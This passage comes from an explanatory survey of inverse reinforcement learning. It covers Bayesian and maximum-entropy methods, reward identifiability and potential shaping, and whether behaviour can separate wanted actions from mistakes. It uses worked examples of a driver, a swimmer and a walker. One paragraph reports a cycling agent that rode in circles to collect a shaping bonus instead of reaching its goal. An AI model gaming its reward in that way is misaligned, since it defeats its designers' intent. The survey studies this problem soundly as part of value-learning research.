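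In their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated two demonstrators. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, while the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards and produced better policies. Neither demonstrator chose actions by the softmax formula that the method assumes, so their errors differed somewhat from the ones it was designed for, but both demonstrators were still much simpler than people.

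The main weakness of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computation it needs. When a proposed reward changes the optimal policy, the computer has to work out the new policy before it can judge the proposal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since introduced a sampler that walks through possible values instead of possible rewards. This reduces the computation because rewards can be calculated from values with simple arithmetic, whereas calculating values from rewards requires planning. The new sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and is the first random-walk sampler for Bayesian IRL to handle continuous spaces.

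### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching feature expectations and asked which of the many matching behaviours to choose. They applied a general principle from statistics, which is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data, because this adds the fewest assumptions. For example, if two routes have the same features, the model should make them equally likely, because nothing in the data favours either.

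When actions have certain outcomes, the principle leads to one formula for the probability of a whole path ζ:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here f_ζ is the path's feature counts (such as its total minutes and dollars), θ is the weights on those features, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over every possible path. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and every path has some chance of being chosen. For a trip with only two routes, this is the same softmax formula as before.

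The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The computer finds them by climbing the gradient of the log-likelihood, which turns out to be very simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the demonstrator saves more time than the current model predicts, the weight on time goes up. When the demonstrator's feature counts match the model's, the gradient is zero and learning stops, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. When actions have certain outcomes, the method also can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

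The table shows the calculation for the driver, with one morning and one evening counted together. Money she pays counts as negative. On average she saves 12.5 minutes and pays 8.75 dollars a day, so her observed counts are 12.5 and −8.75. Each update adds 0.02 times the gradient to the weights.

| | Weights on time and money | Toll road, tunnel | Gradient for time | Gradient for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
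| Start | 0 and 0 | 50%, 50% | +2.5 | −1.25 |
| After 1 update | 0.05 and −0.025 | 65%, 68% | −0.81 | +1.30 |
| After 2 updates | 0.034 and 0.001 | 58%, 58% | +0.86 | −0.02 |
| After 200 updates | 0.22 and 0.22 | 75%, 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first update makes her seem to enjoy paying, because she pays more than someone who picks roads at random. Her tunnel choices then correct this. Her morning choices alone would not, because the gradient is zero for every pair of weights with 10wₜ − 5wₘ = 1.10. The entropy principle determines the predictions of her behaviour, but it can't add information about her values that is missing from her choices.

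The driver's expected feature counts take one line of arithmetic to compute. But in a large network, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes a sum for each state by taking the exponential of each onward path's total reward and adding the results. The probability of taking an action is the share of that sum that comes from paths beginning with that action. A forward pass then starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute how often the driver is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected feature counts.

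### The Pittsburgh taxis

This efficiency allowed the largest test of IRL at the time. Ziebart and colleagues collected satellite-positioning records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, each a stretch of road, and described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

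| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, with nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model did best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant but small. Assuming that taxi drivers take the fastest route gives most of the accuracy, and learning adds about six percentage points. The experiment tested only how well the models predicted the drivers' routes. It could not check whether the learned weights were right, because nobody knew what the drivers really valued.

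The last two rows differ because the models assign probability differently. Suppose the toll road forks halfway into two equally quick bridges. A model that applies softmax at each junction still gives the toll road 75%, since its best continuation is as good as before. The maximum entropy model applies softmax to whole routes. There are now two toll routes, each three times as likely as the free one, so the toll road gets 86%. An observer who saw the driver take the toll road three times in four would infer a reward of 1.10 for it using the junction model, but only 0.41 using the route model.

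Ziebart and colleagues consider it a defect that the junction model can give equally good routes different probabilities depending on where they branch. This criticism is fair if the routes are distinct options. But if the driver doesn't care which bridge she crosses, opening another one should not make her more willing to pay the toll, and the junction model handles this case better. Economists call this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. On the taxi data, the whole-route model does better by about one percentage point.

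### When the outcome is partly luck

A more definite fault of the 2008 method is that it makes gambles look too attractive when actions have uncertain outcomes. This happens because Ziebart and colleagues approximated the effect of chance by multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the state transitions along it.

Suppose the toll road now saves 20 minutes on half the mornings and nothing on the rest. The average saving is still 10 minutes, so with weights of 0.22 the average reward is still 1.10, and a softmax-rational driver who cannot see the traffic in advance takes the toll road 75% of the time, as before. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves. A good morning has a reward of 3.30, whose exponential is 27, and a bad one has −1.10, whose exponential is a third. The average is about 13.7, against 1 for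 the free road, so the formula predicts that she takes the toll road 93% of the time, as if she could partly choose which kind of morning she gets. An observer who relied on it would misread her 75% rate as caution or as indifference to time.

In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy. This adds up only the uncertainty in the agent's own actions, each given what she knows when she takes it:

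H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Gleave and Toyer explain that causal entropy helps because it leaves out the randomness of the world. The entropy of a whole path includes that randomness, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. If the world has no randomness, the two entropies are identical, which is why maximising path entropy did no harm in Ziebart's road network.

The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature expectations has the form

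π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

This is Bellman's equation with a softer version of the maximum, and it averages over chance before taking the exponential. It correctly gives the driver 75%. Tom's dinners were worth an average of 5.42 to him under this same model, which economists developed separately.

Gleave and Toyer begin their derivation by looking for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. The standard method for solving such a problem gives each unit of mismatch a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. These multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. The recovered reward is thus whatever set of weights makes a softmax planner reproduce the observed averages. To call it what the person wants, we must also assume that she is such a planner and that her reward depends on those features and no others.

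### Planning inside the loop

Nearly all these algorithms are computationally demanding because they solve an entire forward reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. In the general recipe from Daniel Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, the algorithm guesses a reward, solves for the optimal policy under it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. Toussaint (2024), in the lecture slides *Inverse RL*, marks the policy-solving line of the pseudocode with "RL problem!"

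Abbeel and Ng's 30 rounds on the motorway therefore meant solving the motorway planning problem 30 times for each driving style. PolicyWalk saves some work by keeping the current policy and updating it only when a new reward makes it suboptimal, but a walk can take many thousands of steps. Maximum entropy needs backward and forward passes at every update, and the taxi study saved time by considering only a smaller set of reasonably good routes. Only Ng and Russell's programme for a fully known policy avoids planning, because it can use a single matrix inversion instead, but few observers know the full policy.

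As originally published, all of these algorithms also need a model of how the world responds to actions, or at least a simulator. This is reasonable for a road map, but for a person's whole life it would mean predicting the results of everything she might have done instead.

Brown lists some ways to reduce the work. The computer can estimate Z from a sample of paths instead of all of them. It can also alternate between small improvements to the policy and the reward, without solving either completely. Neural and adversarial versions of IRL use this shortcut to handle problems such as controlling simulated robots.

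In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL, and most neural versions are based on it. Researchers generally replace the hand-picked features with a network that learns its own, which makes the resulting reward much harder to interpret than two weights on minutes and dollars. The linear programme and feature matching now matter mainly for teaching and as the basis of later methods. Bayesian IRL remains useful where a system needs to estimate its own uncertainty, for instance to decide which demonstration to ask for next or whether it has seen enough.

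## How much can behaviour reveal about a reward, even if the person never errs?

Some of the ambiguity in these algorithms would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the person turns rewards into choices and could watch her forever. Researchers have worked out how much would remain. Whether it matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for.

### Rewards that fit anything

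A reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell had to guard against, fits anything a person who never errs might do. Other rewards that fit can be nearly as simple. Brown's slides show a robot's path across a toy grid and give five rewards that would explain it. One makes a certain kind of square worth 1, another kind worth −1 and the rest worth nothing. Another uses 10 and −10 instead. Of the last two, one makes every square worth zero and the other makes every square worth the same constant.

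Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some of this ambiguity is only about units. Doubling every reward is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every state's reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, provided the task never ends. If the task can end, a bonus for every step gives a reason to prolong it. No experiment could tell such equivalent rewards apart, but this doesn't matter because they favour the same behaviour.

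The zero reward is different, because a person who cares about nothing is not the same as one who cares about something. Yet even if a person always chooses perfectly, more experiments can't rule out a zero reward, because someone with no preferences may do anything, including what someone with strong preferences would do. Amin and Singh therefore don't require an algorithm to recognise people who care about nothing, only to get everyone else's reward right.

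A softmax-rational person's behaviour reveals more about her reward than a perfect chooser's does, because the more reward a mistake would lose her, the less often she makes it. With a zero reward she would choose every action equally often, so any uneven pattern of choices rules out a zero reward. If the observer knows her β, the pattern also fixes the scale of her rewards.

### Potential shaping

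A subtler ambiguity comes from work on a different problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked when a programmer can add bonus rewards to speed up a machine's learning without changing what it learns to do. In slides on the paper, which share its title, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a machine for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The machine rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

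The cure is to give each state a potential, Φ(s), which works like height. The machine earns a bonus for climbing and pays for descending:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, a lap now earns nothing. With discounting, the bonuses along any route still cancel, because each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step subtracts it. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, as long as the final state has a potential of zero. The total reward for every route from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can alter the best policy in some environment.

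The ability to add a bonus without changing behaviour is useful to programmers but a problem for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the bonus is there.

For example, suppose a swimmer at home wants to get to the beach, which is worth 10 to her. Walking there takes effort, which subtracts 6 from her reward. She can instead go to the station, which subtracts 1, and take a train, whose fare subtracts 2. Going home from the station also subtracts 1. There are three states (home, station and beach), the discount factor is 0.9, and the trip ends at the beach. We then shape her reward with a potential of 10 at the station and 0 elsewhere.

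| Choice | True reward | Shaped reward | Q, true | Q, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: walk to the beach | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Home: go to the station | −1 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Station: take the train | 8 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Station: go home | −1 | −11 | 4.58 | −5.42 |

Under both rewards, she should go to the station and take the train. Under the first, she wants to swim and puts up with the station. Under the second, she loves arriving at the station and accepts a loss of 2 to go to the beach only because continuing the game by going home is worse. Both Q-values at the station are 10 lower under the second reward, so the gap between them is the same. A softmax-rational swimmer therefore chooses each action with the same probability under either reward.

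### What a softmax-rational person leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits a softmax-rational planner, using the maximum causal entropy model. Let π(a|s) be the frequency with which she takes each action, and let λ be 1/β. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

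produces exactly her policy, and v turns out to be her value function under that reward. No other rewards fit. The observer can read π from her behaviour, but nothing in her behaviour tells him v.

They also explain the result with a simple count. With n states and k actions in each, a reward has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the frequencies in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state.

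These are the swimmer's behaviour and three of the rewards that fit it when β = 1. The beach has v = 0 throughout.

| Choice | How often | v = 0 at home and station | v = 6.33 at home, 8.04 at station | v = 6.33 at home, −1.96 at station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: walk | 9.7% | −2.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Home: station | 90.3% | −0.10 | −1 | 8 |
| Station: train | 96.4% | −0.04 | 8 | −2 |
| Station: home | 3.6% | −3.34 | −1 | −11 |

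The last two columns are the true and shaped rewards from before. The column for v = 0 describes someone who values each action only according to how often she takes it. The future is always worth zero to her, so this reward would give the same policy in any environment, and planning with it is the same as behavioural cloning. An IRL algorithm could therefore fit the data perfectly and still have none of the advantages over copying that made people want to learn a reward.

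Later work has extended this result but has not removed the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that the same kinds of ambiguity remain when the person chooses actions by applying softmax to a perfect planner's values, as in Bayesian IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen.

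### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues compare what the data leave uncertain about the reward with what the user needs to know. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. If the swimmer only wants a machine to plan her trips in the world where it watched her, the true and shaped rewards will serve her equally well. Their theorems imply the following for three kinds of unlimited data.

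| Data | What stays open | Enough to plan in the same environment? | Enough in a changed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the best actions of a perfect chooser | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes | No |
| The frequencies of a softmax-rational person's choices | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action | Yes | No |
| Softmax comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | The reward for steps that cannot happen | Yes | Only if no new steps become possible |

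Comparisons reveal more because they can isolate a single step. Someone who compares "go to the station" with "do nothing" reveals what going to the station is worth to her, apart from what follows it. This assumes that her errors follow the softmax formula exactly and that she answers an unlimited number of questions.

The harm comes when the environment changes. Suppose the path to the station floods, and anyone who sets out along it ends up back at home. Under her true reward, the swimmer should walk to the beach, which is worth 4, because trying the path first is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. But suppose a machine has learned the shaped reward as a number for each action, averaged over where that action used to lead, which gives 8 for setting out for the station. Under that reward, setting out forever is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the machine would keep sending her down the flooded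 path.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a reason learned rewards fail in new environments. The shaping formula remains safe after the flood. If the machine applied it to the new outcome, a failed attempt would earn −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, and the machine would send her on the direct walk. But the formula gives 8 for a trip that reaches the station. The data include no trip in which someone set out for the station and ended up at home, so they give the machine no basis for replacing the 8 with −1.

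Chance causes a similar problem. For the driver whose toll road was unpredictably jammed on half the mornings, a clear run was worth 3.30 and a jam −1.10, which averages 1.10. If the two values were swapped, so that she preferred jams to clear runs, the average and her choices would be the same. But if the city eliminated the jams, she would take the toll road 96% of the time under her true reward and 25% of the time under the swapped one.

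Skalse and colleagues prove a very general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any value, some reward function that fits all the old data gives the action that expected reward. This is a worst case, and when the probabilities change only slightly, it takes extreme rewards to shift the expected reward much. If the chance of a clear run rises from 50% to 51%, the toll road's expected reward shifts by 1 only if the rewards for a clear run and a jam differ by 100. An observer who can rule out such large differences is fairly safe from small changes. The result also requires that the reward can vary with an action's outcome. If it depends only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the flooded path remains a problem.

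Value alignment needs a reward that remains valid after such changes, because a capable machine will alter people's circumstances and is often built to do so. Cao and colleagues trace the point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does, so rules fitted to past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) make a related distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a reward used to imitate a demonstrator only has to help the imitation, but one used to understand her must match her true intentions.

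### Assuming the ambiguity away

An observer can get a single answer by restricting the rewards he considers, commonly to those that depend only on the state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials Φ make Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] independent of the action in every state.

The swimmer's world meets this condition. From home she can reach the station or the beach, so those two must have equal potentials. From the station she can reach home or the beach, so those two must as well. All three potentials are therefore equal, which leaves only a constant undetermined.

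With the beach fixed at 0, exactly one reward of this kind fits her behaviour. It gives −6 for each step that starts at home and 2.4 for each step that starts at the station. But this reward is wrong, because the swimmer minds walking and paying fares, not being at home, and a reward that depends only on places can't express that. The theorem guarantees the right answer only if the assumption is true. Fu and colleagues built the same restriction into a neural method to make its rewards transfer.

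Other researchers choose among the candidate rewards in different ways. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one representative by a least-squares rule and proves how accurately limited data can recover it. This makes the answer stable, but it is not necessarily the reward the person has in mind. When exact recovery is impossible in a two-player game, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads the second player to respond to the first in roughly the same way.

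### Watching the same person in different environments

The other remedy is better data. Suppose the observer also sees the swimmer in a hurry, when her discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9. All four rewards fit her usual behaviour, but they predict different behaviour when she is in a hurry.

| Reward | Walks from home, γ = 0.9 | Walks from home, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 73% |
| Shaped, averaged over old outcomes | 10% | 5% |
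| Habit (v = 0) | 10% | 10% |
| Places only | 10% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues proved that two such observations are often enough. If two rewards both fit the person in both settings, the difference between them must look like shaping in each. So there must be functions w and w̃ with

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where the tilde marks the second setting. If this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the point the other way round: identification fails if one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

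In the swimmer's case, with w = 0 at the beach, the two choices that lead there force w and w̃ to be equal at home and at the station. Going from home to the station then requires 0.9w(station) = 0.5w(station), so w(station) is 0. Going back likewise requires w(home) to be 0. The observer has therefore recovered her true reward with no ambiguity.

Observing her in a different environment can also help identify the reward, but not every difference between environments is enough. Suppose her discount factor stays at 0.9 and the path to the station is partly flooded, so that half her attempts fail and leave her at home. The equation now requires only that w(home) equal w(station), and their shared value can be any number. Rewards of 14 for walking, 0 for going to the station, 18 for the train and 0 for going home would fit her behaviour in both settings just as well as the true 4, −1, 8 and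 −1.

Cao and colleagues warn that, in practice, when two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the reward. But a machine may not need to know the whole reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that if the transition matrices of several environments are linearly independent, the learned reward will transfer even when the data do not fully identify it.

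### Choosing what to watch

If some environments are more informative than others, an observer should choose them carefully. Amin and Singh studied this for a perfect chooser whose reward depends on her state. They first imagined an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. He proceeds in three stages:

1. He pairs up the states and lets her either stay where she is or switch to the partner state. Each experiment halves the candidates for her favourite state.
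2. He finds her least favourite state in the same way.
3. For every other state, he offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. He adjusts the odds until she is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough. Economists have long used similar gambles to measure utility.

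Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for anyone to have so much power over another agent's world, so they also tried a more limited experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, she may care only about x, or she may also like a square y on the way. New walls that separate the route to x from the route to y can show which. In their simulations, one square in a 10-by-10 maze was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with many settings of Ng and Russell's linear programme. Even the best combination of maze and settings got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average. They then proposed a greedy rule that picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and proved that it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible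 strategy.

The layout of an environment can affect how much behaviour reveals about a reward, even when the features stay the same. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first because the second grid's routes never force a choice between certain features.

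*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for cases where demonstrations are harder to obtain than changes to the environment. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily alter an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. The algorithm first cycles through the available settings to estimate the reward roughly. It then collects demonstrations in whichever setting would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many settings there are. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

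These guarantees require the expert to be softmax-rational with a known β, and the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert's choices fall short of the softmax model's. Some error may remain in settings outside the available set, however long the algorithm runs.

This is much harder to apply to a person's values. An experimenter can change the friction of a table, but he can't have someone live through the same career under several sets of consequences. Ordinary life supplies some variety, since prices change, people move and new technologies arrive. But all these methods assume that the person's reward stays the same from one environment to the next. If someone moves from a village to a city and starts spending her evenings differently, she may be pursuing her old tastes in a new place, or the city may have changed what she likes.

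## Can behaviour show which actions were wanted and which were mistakes?

Watching the same person in several environments can narrow down her reward function, but only if the observer knows her planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into behaviour. Nobody knows the planner of a real person, so the observer has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

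Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate wanted actions from mistakes. They describe a person as a pair of a planner p and a reward R. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π has to find the right pair among all those that produce it.

Suppose the walker sets off north from her corner towards the café, as before. Here are four pairs that explain it.

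| How she chooses | What she wants | Why she goes north |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally, taking the action with the highest value | 10 for the café, 6 for noodles, −1 for each move | North is worth 3.85 and east 3.5 |
| Anti-rationally, taking the action with the lowest value | −10 for the café, −6 for noodles, +1 for each move | North is worth −3.85 and east −3.5 |
| By fixed habit, whatever her reward | Nothing | She always goes north from there |
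| Greedily, looking only at the next reward | 1 for each move she in fact makes, 0 for any other | North earns 1 and east earns 0 |

A machine that believed the anti-rational explanation and tried to help would keep her away from food for as long as it could.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

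Observing the walker in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If roadworks make her turn east, the rational and anti-rational explanations both predict the turn, because minimising −R is the same calculation as maximising R. The ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows in advance what she would do in every possible situation. They also cite a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward. An observer who hasn't ruled out any reward functions can't exclude that one.

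### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

A preference for simple explanations is usually an easy way around theorems of this kind. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The same preference ought to help here, because "She likes the café" looks much simpler than a list of habits covering every square of the grid.

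Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any planner and reward that together reproduce everything a person would do. A program that contains both can compute her policy by running the planner on the reward, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair.
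2. Take the shortest program for her policy. A few more instructions turn it into a planner that ignores its input, and a reward of zero takes almost no space. The habit pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the policy.
3. It follows that the habit pair is about as simple as any pair that fits. The same goes for the greedy pair in the table and its negative.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally complex.

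The habit pair doesn't need a long list because it can use whatever compression makes the policy short.

These steps show only that bad explanations are among the simplest. Simplicity favours them over the truth only if the true pair is noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove. Their main reason is that a true account of someone's planner must specify how far she falls short of her own goals in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each product.

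They also argue that this information is not in the behaviour. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to a famous puzzle about gambles are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. Two observers with the same complete record of someone's behaviour could therefore disagree about which actions were wanted and which were mistakes, and their judgements would partly reflect their own backgrounds.

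If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the habit pair over the true one. The usual version halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program, so a true pair 20 bits longer than the habit pair would start out about a million times less probable. No observation could change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The conjecture would fail if people had a simple planner and a simple reward. The shortest program for their behaviour might then run the planner on the reward, making the true pair as simple as the habit pair. But an observer still could not use simplicity to tell the true reward from its negative. "Minimise this cost" is as short an instruction as "maximise this reward", and control engineers use the two interchangeably.

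The proof also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one that writes the true pair as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as picking the largest number or reversing a sign are short. This is a mild assumption, though "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the habit pair among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard bad pairs, but it still allows an observer to explain half of someone's life by habit and the other half by a greedy love of whatever she does.

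### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, without proving a theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this problem easy because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and says it remains wide open.

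For Christiano, the error model "isn't an afterthought", because people hope inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) will let machines outperform the experts they learn from. A machine that only needs to match an expert can use IRL or copy her, but one meant to do better has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and only a model of her mistakes can provide that information.

Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour would include all her mistakes without labelling them. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he wanted safety researchers to work on the remaining problem of telling mistakes apart from wanted actions.

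He doubts that cognitive science will fill the gap. A model of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Scientists might also find that the question has no clear answer. If they did find a principled way to say what the brain optimises, he thinks the answer would most likely be something like reproductive success, which people don't want machines to pursue for them.

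Christiano still considers the approach promising. He thinks it already works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. It would probably not work for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread well beyond any such domain.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

One reply is to list the kinds of mistake people make and infer a person's mistakes along with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

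Hyperbolic discounting is one model of inconsistent choice. It divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to her now. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days, worth 3.44, to 100 dollars in 30 days, worth 3.23. After 30 days she changes her mind and takes the 100. With the exponential discounting used in a standard Markov decision process, her preference would not change as the rewards got closer.

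In the paper's terms, a naive agent does not foresee such reversals because she assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts them.

The paper's main example is a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she wanted doughnuts all along, she should have gone to the other branch, which was nearer her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. An observer who allows only for random mistakes has to conclude that she is very prone to them.

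Naive planning explains the walk better, and it also limits what the café can be worth to her. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 and k is 1, and ignore the effort of walking. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps from the start and the café is 8, so she sets out for the café only if its worth divided by 9 exceeds 10/6, which means it is worth more than 15. When the other doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3, she gives in only if the café's worth divided by 4 is less than 10/2, which means it is worth less than 20. The observer therefore concludes that she values the café more than the doughnuts she ate.

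Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop. If the detour is 10 steps and she is sophisticated, the café is worth between about 18.3 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would have settled for the nearer doughnuts, and if it were worth more, she could have taken the direct route without stopping at the second shop.

Evans and colleagues infer the bias from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance, as these calculations do. Their program also infers the agent's rewards, her beliefs, her discount rate k, how random her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. It starts with every value in a fixed range equally likely and applies Bayes' theorem to the observed walks. The result is often several possible explanations, each with a probability. For instance, if the noodle shop is closed when Beth takes her long walk, she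 may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

The authors had no true preferences to check the answers against, so they compared them with people's judgements:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them earlier walks suggesting that she liked the café. Asked to rate four explanations, people preferred giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation for Beth's.
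- Another 71 people saw one of the two walks without this background and explained it in their own words. The model and the people agreed on the three best of four types of explanation. Both put false beliefs and ordinary preferences ahead of time inconsistency.
- A further 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so.

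The last result is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split. The share of people who give an answer is also not the same as a probability. The other two results are better evidence that the model's inferences about temptation and ignorance somewhat resemble people's.

The theorem still applies to the model, because Evans and colleagues chose which planners it could consider. Every agent on their list tries to get what she wants, so the list excludes agents who do the opposite. This restriction is sensible, but it did not come from the data. The human judges presumably make the same assumption, so their agreement can't confirm it. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

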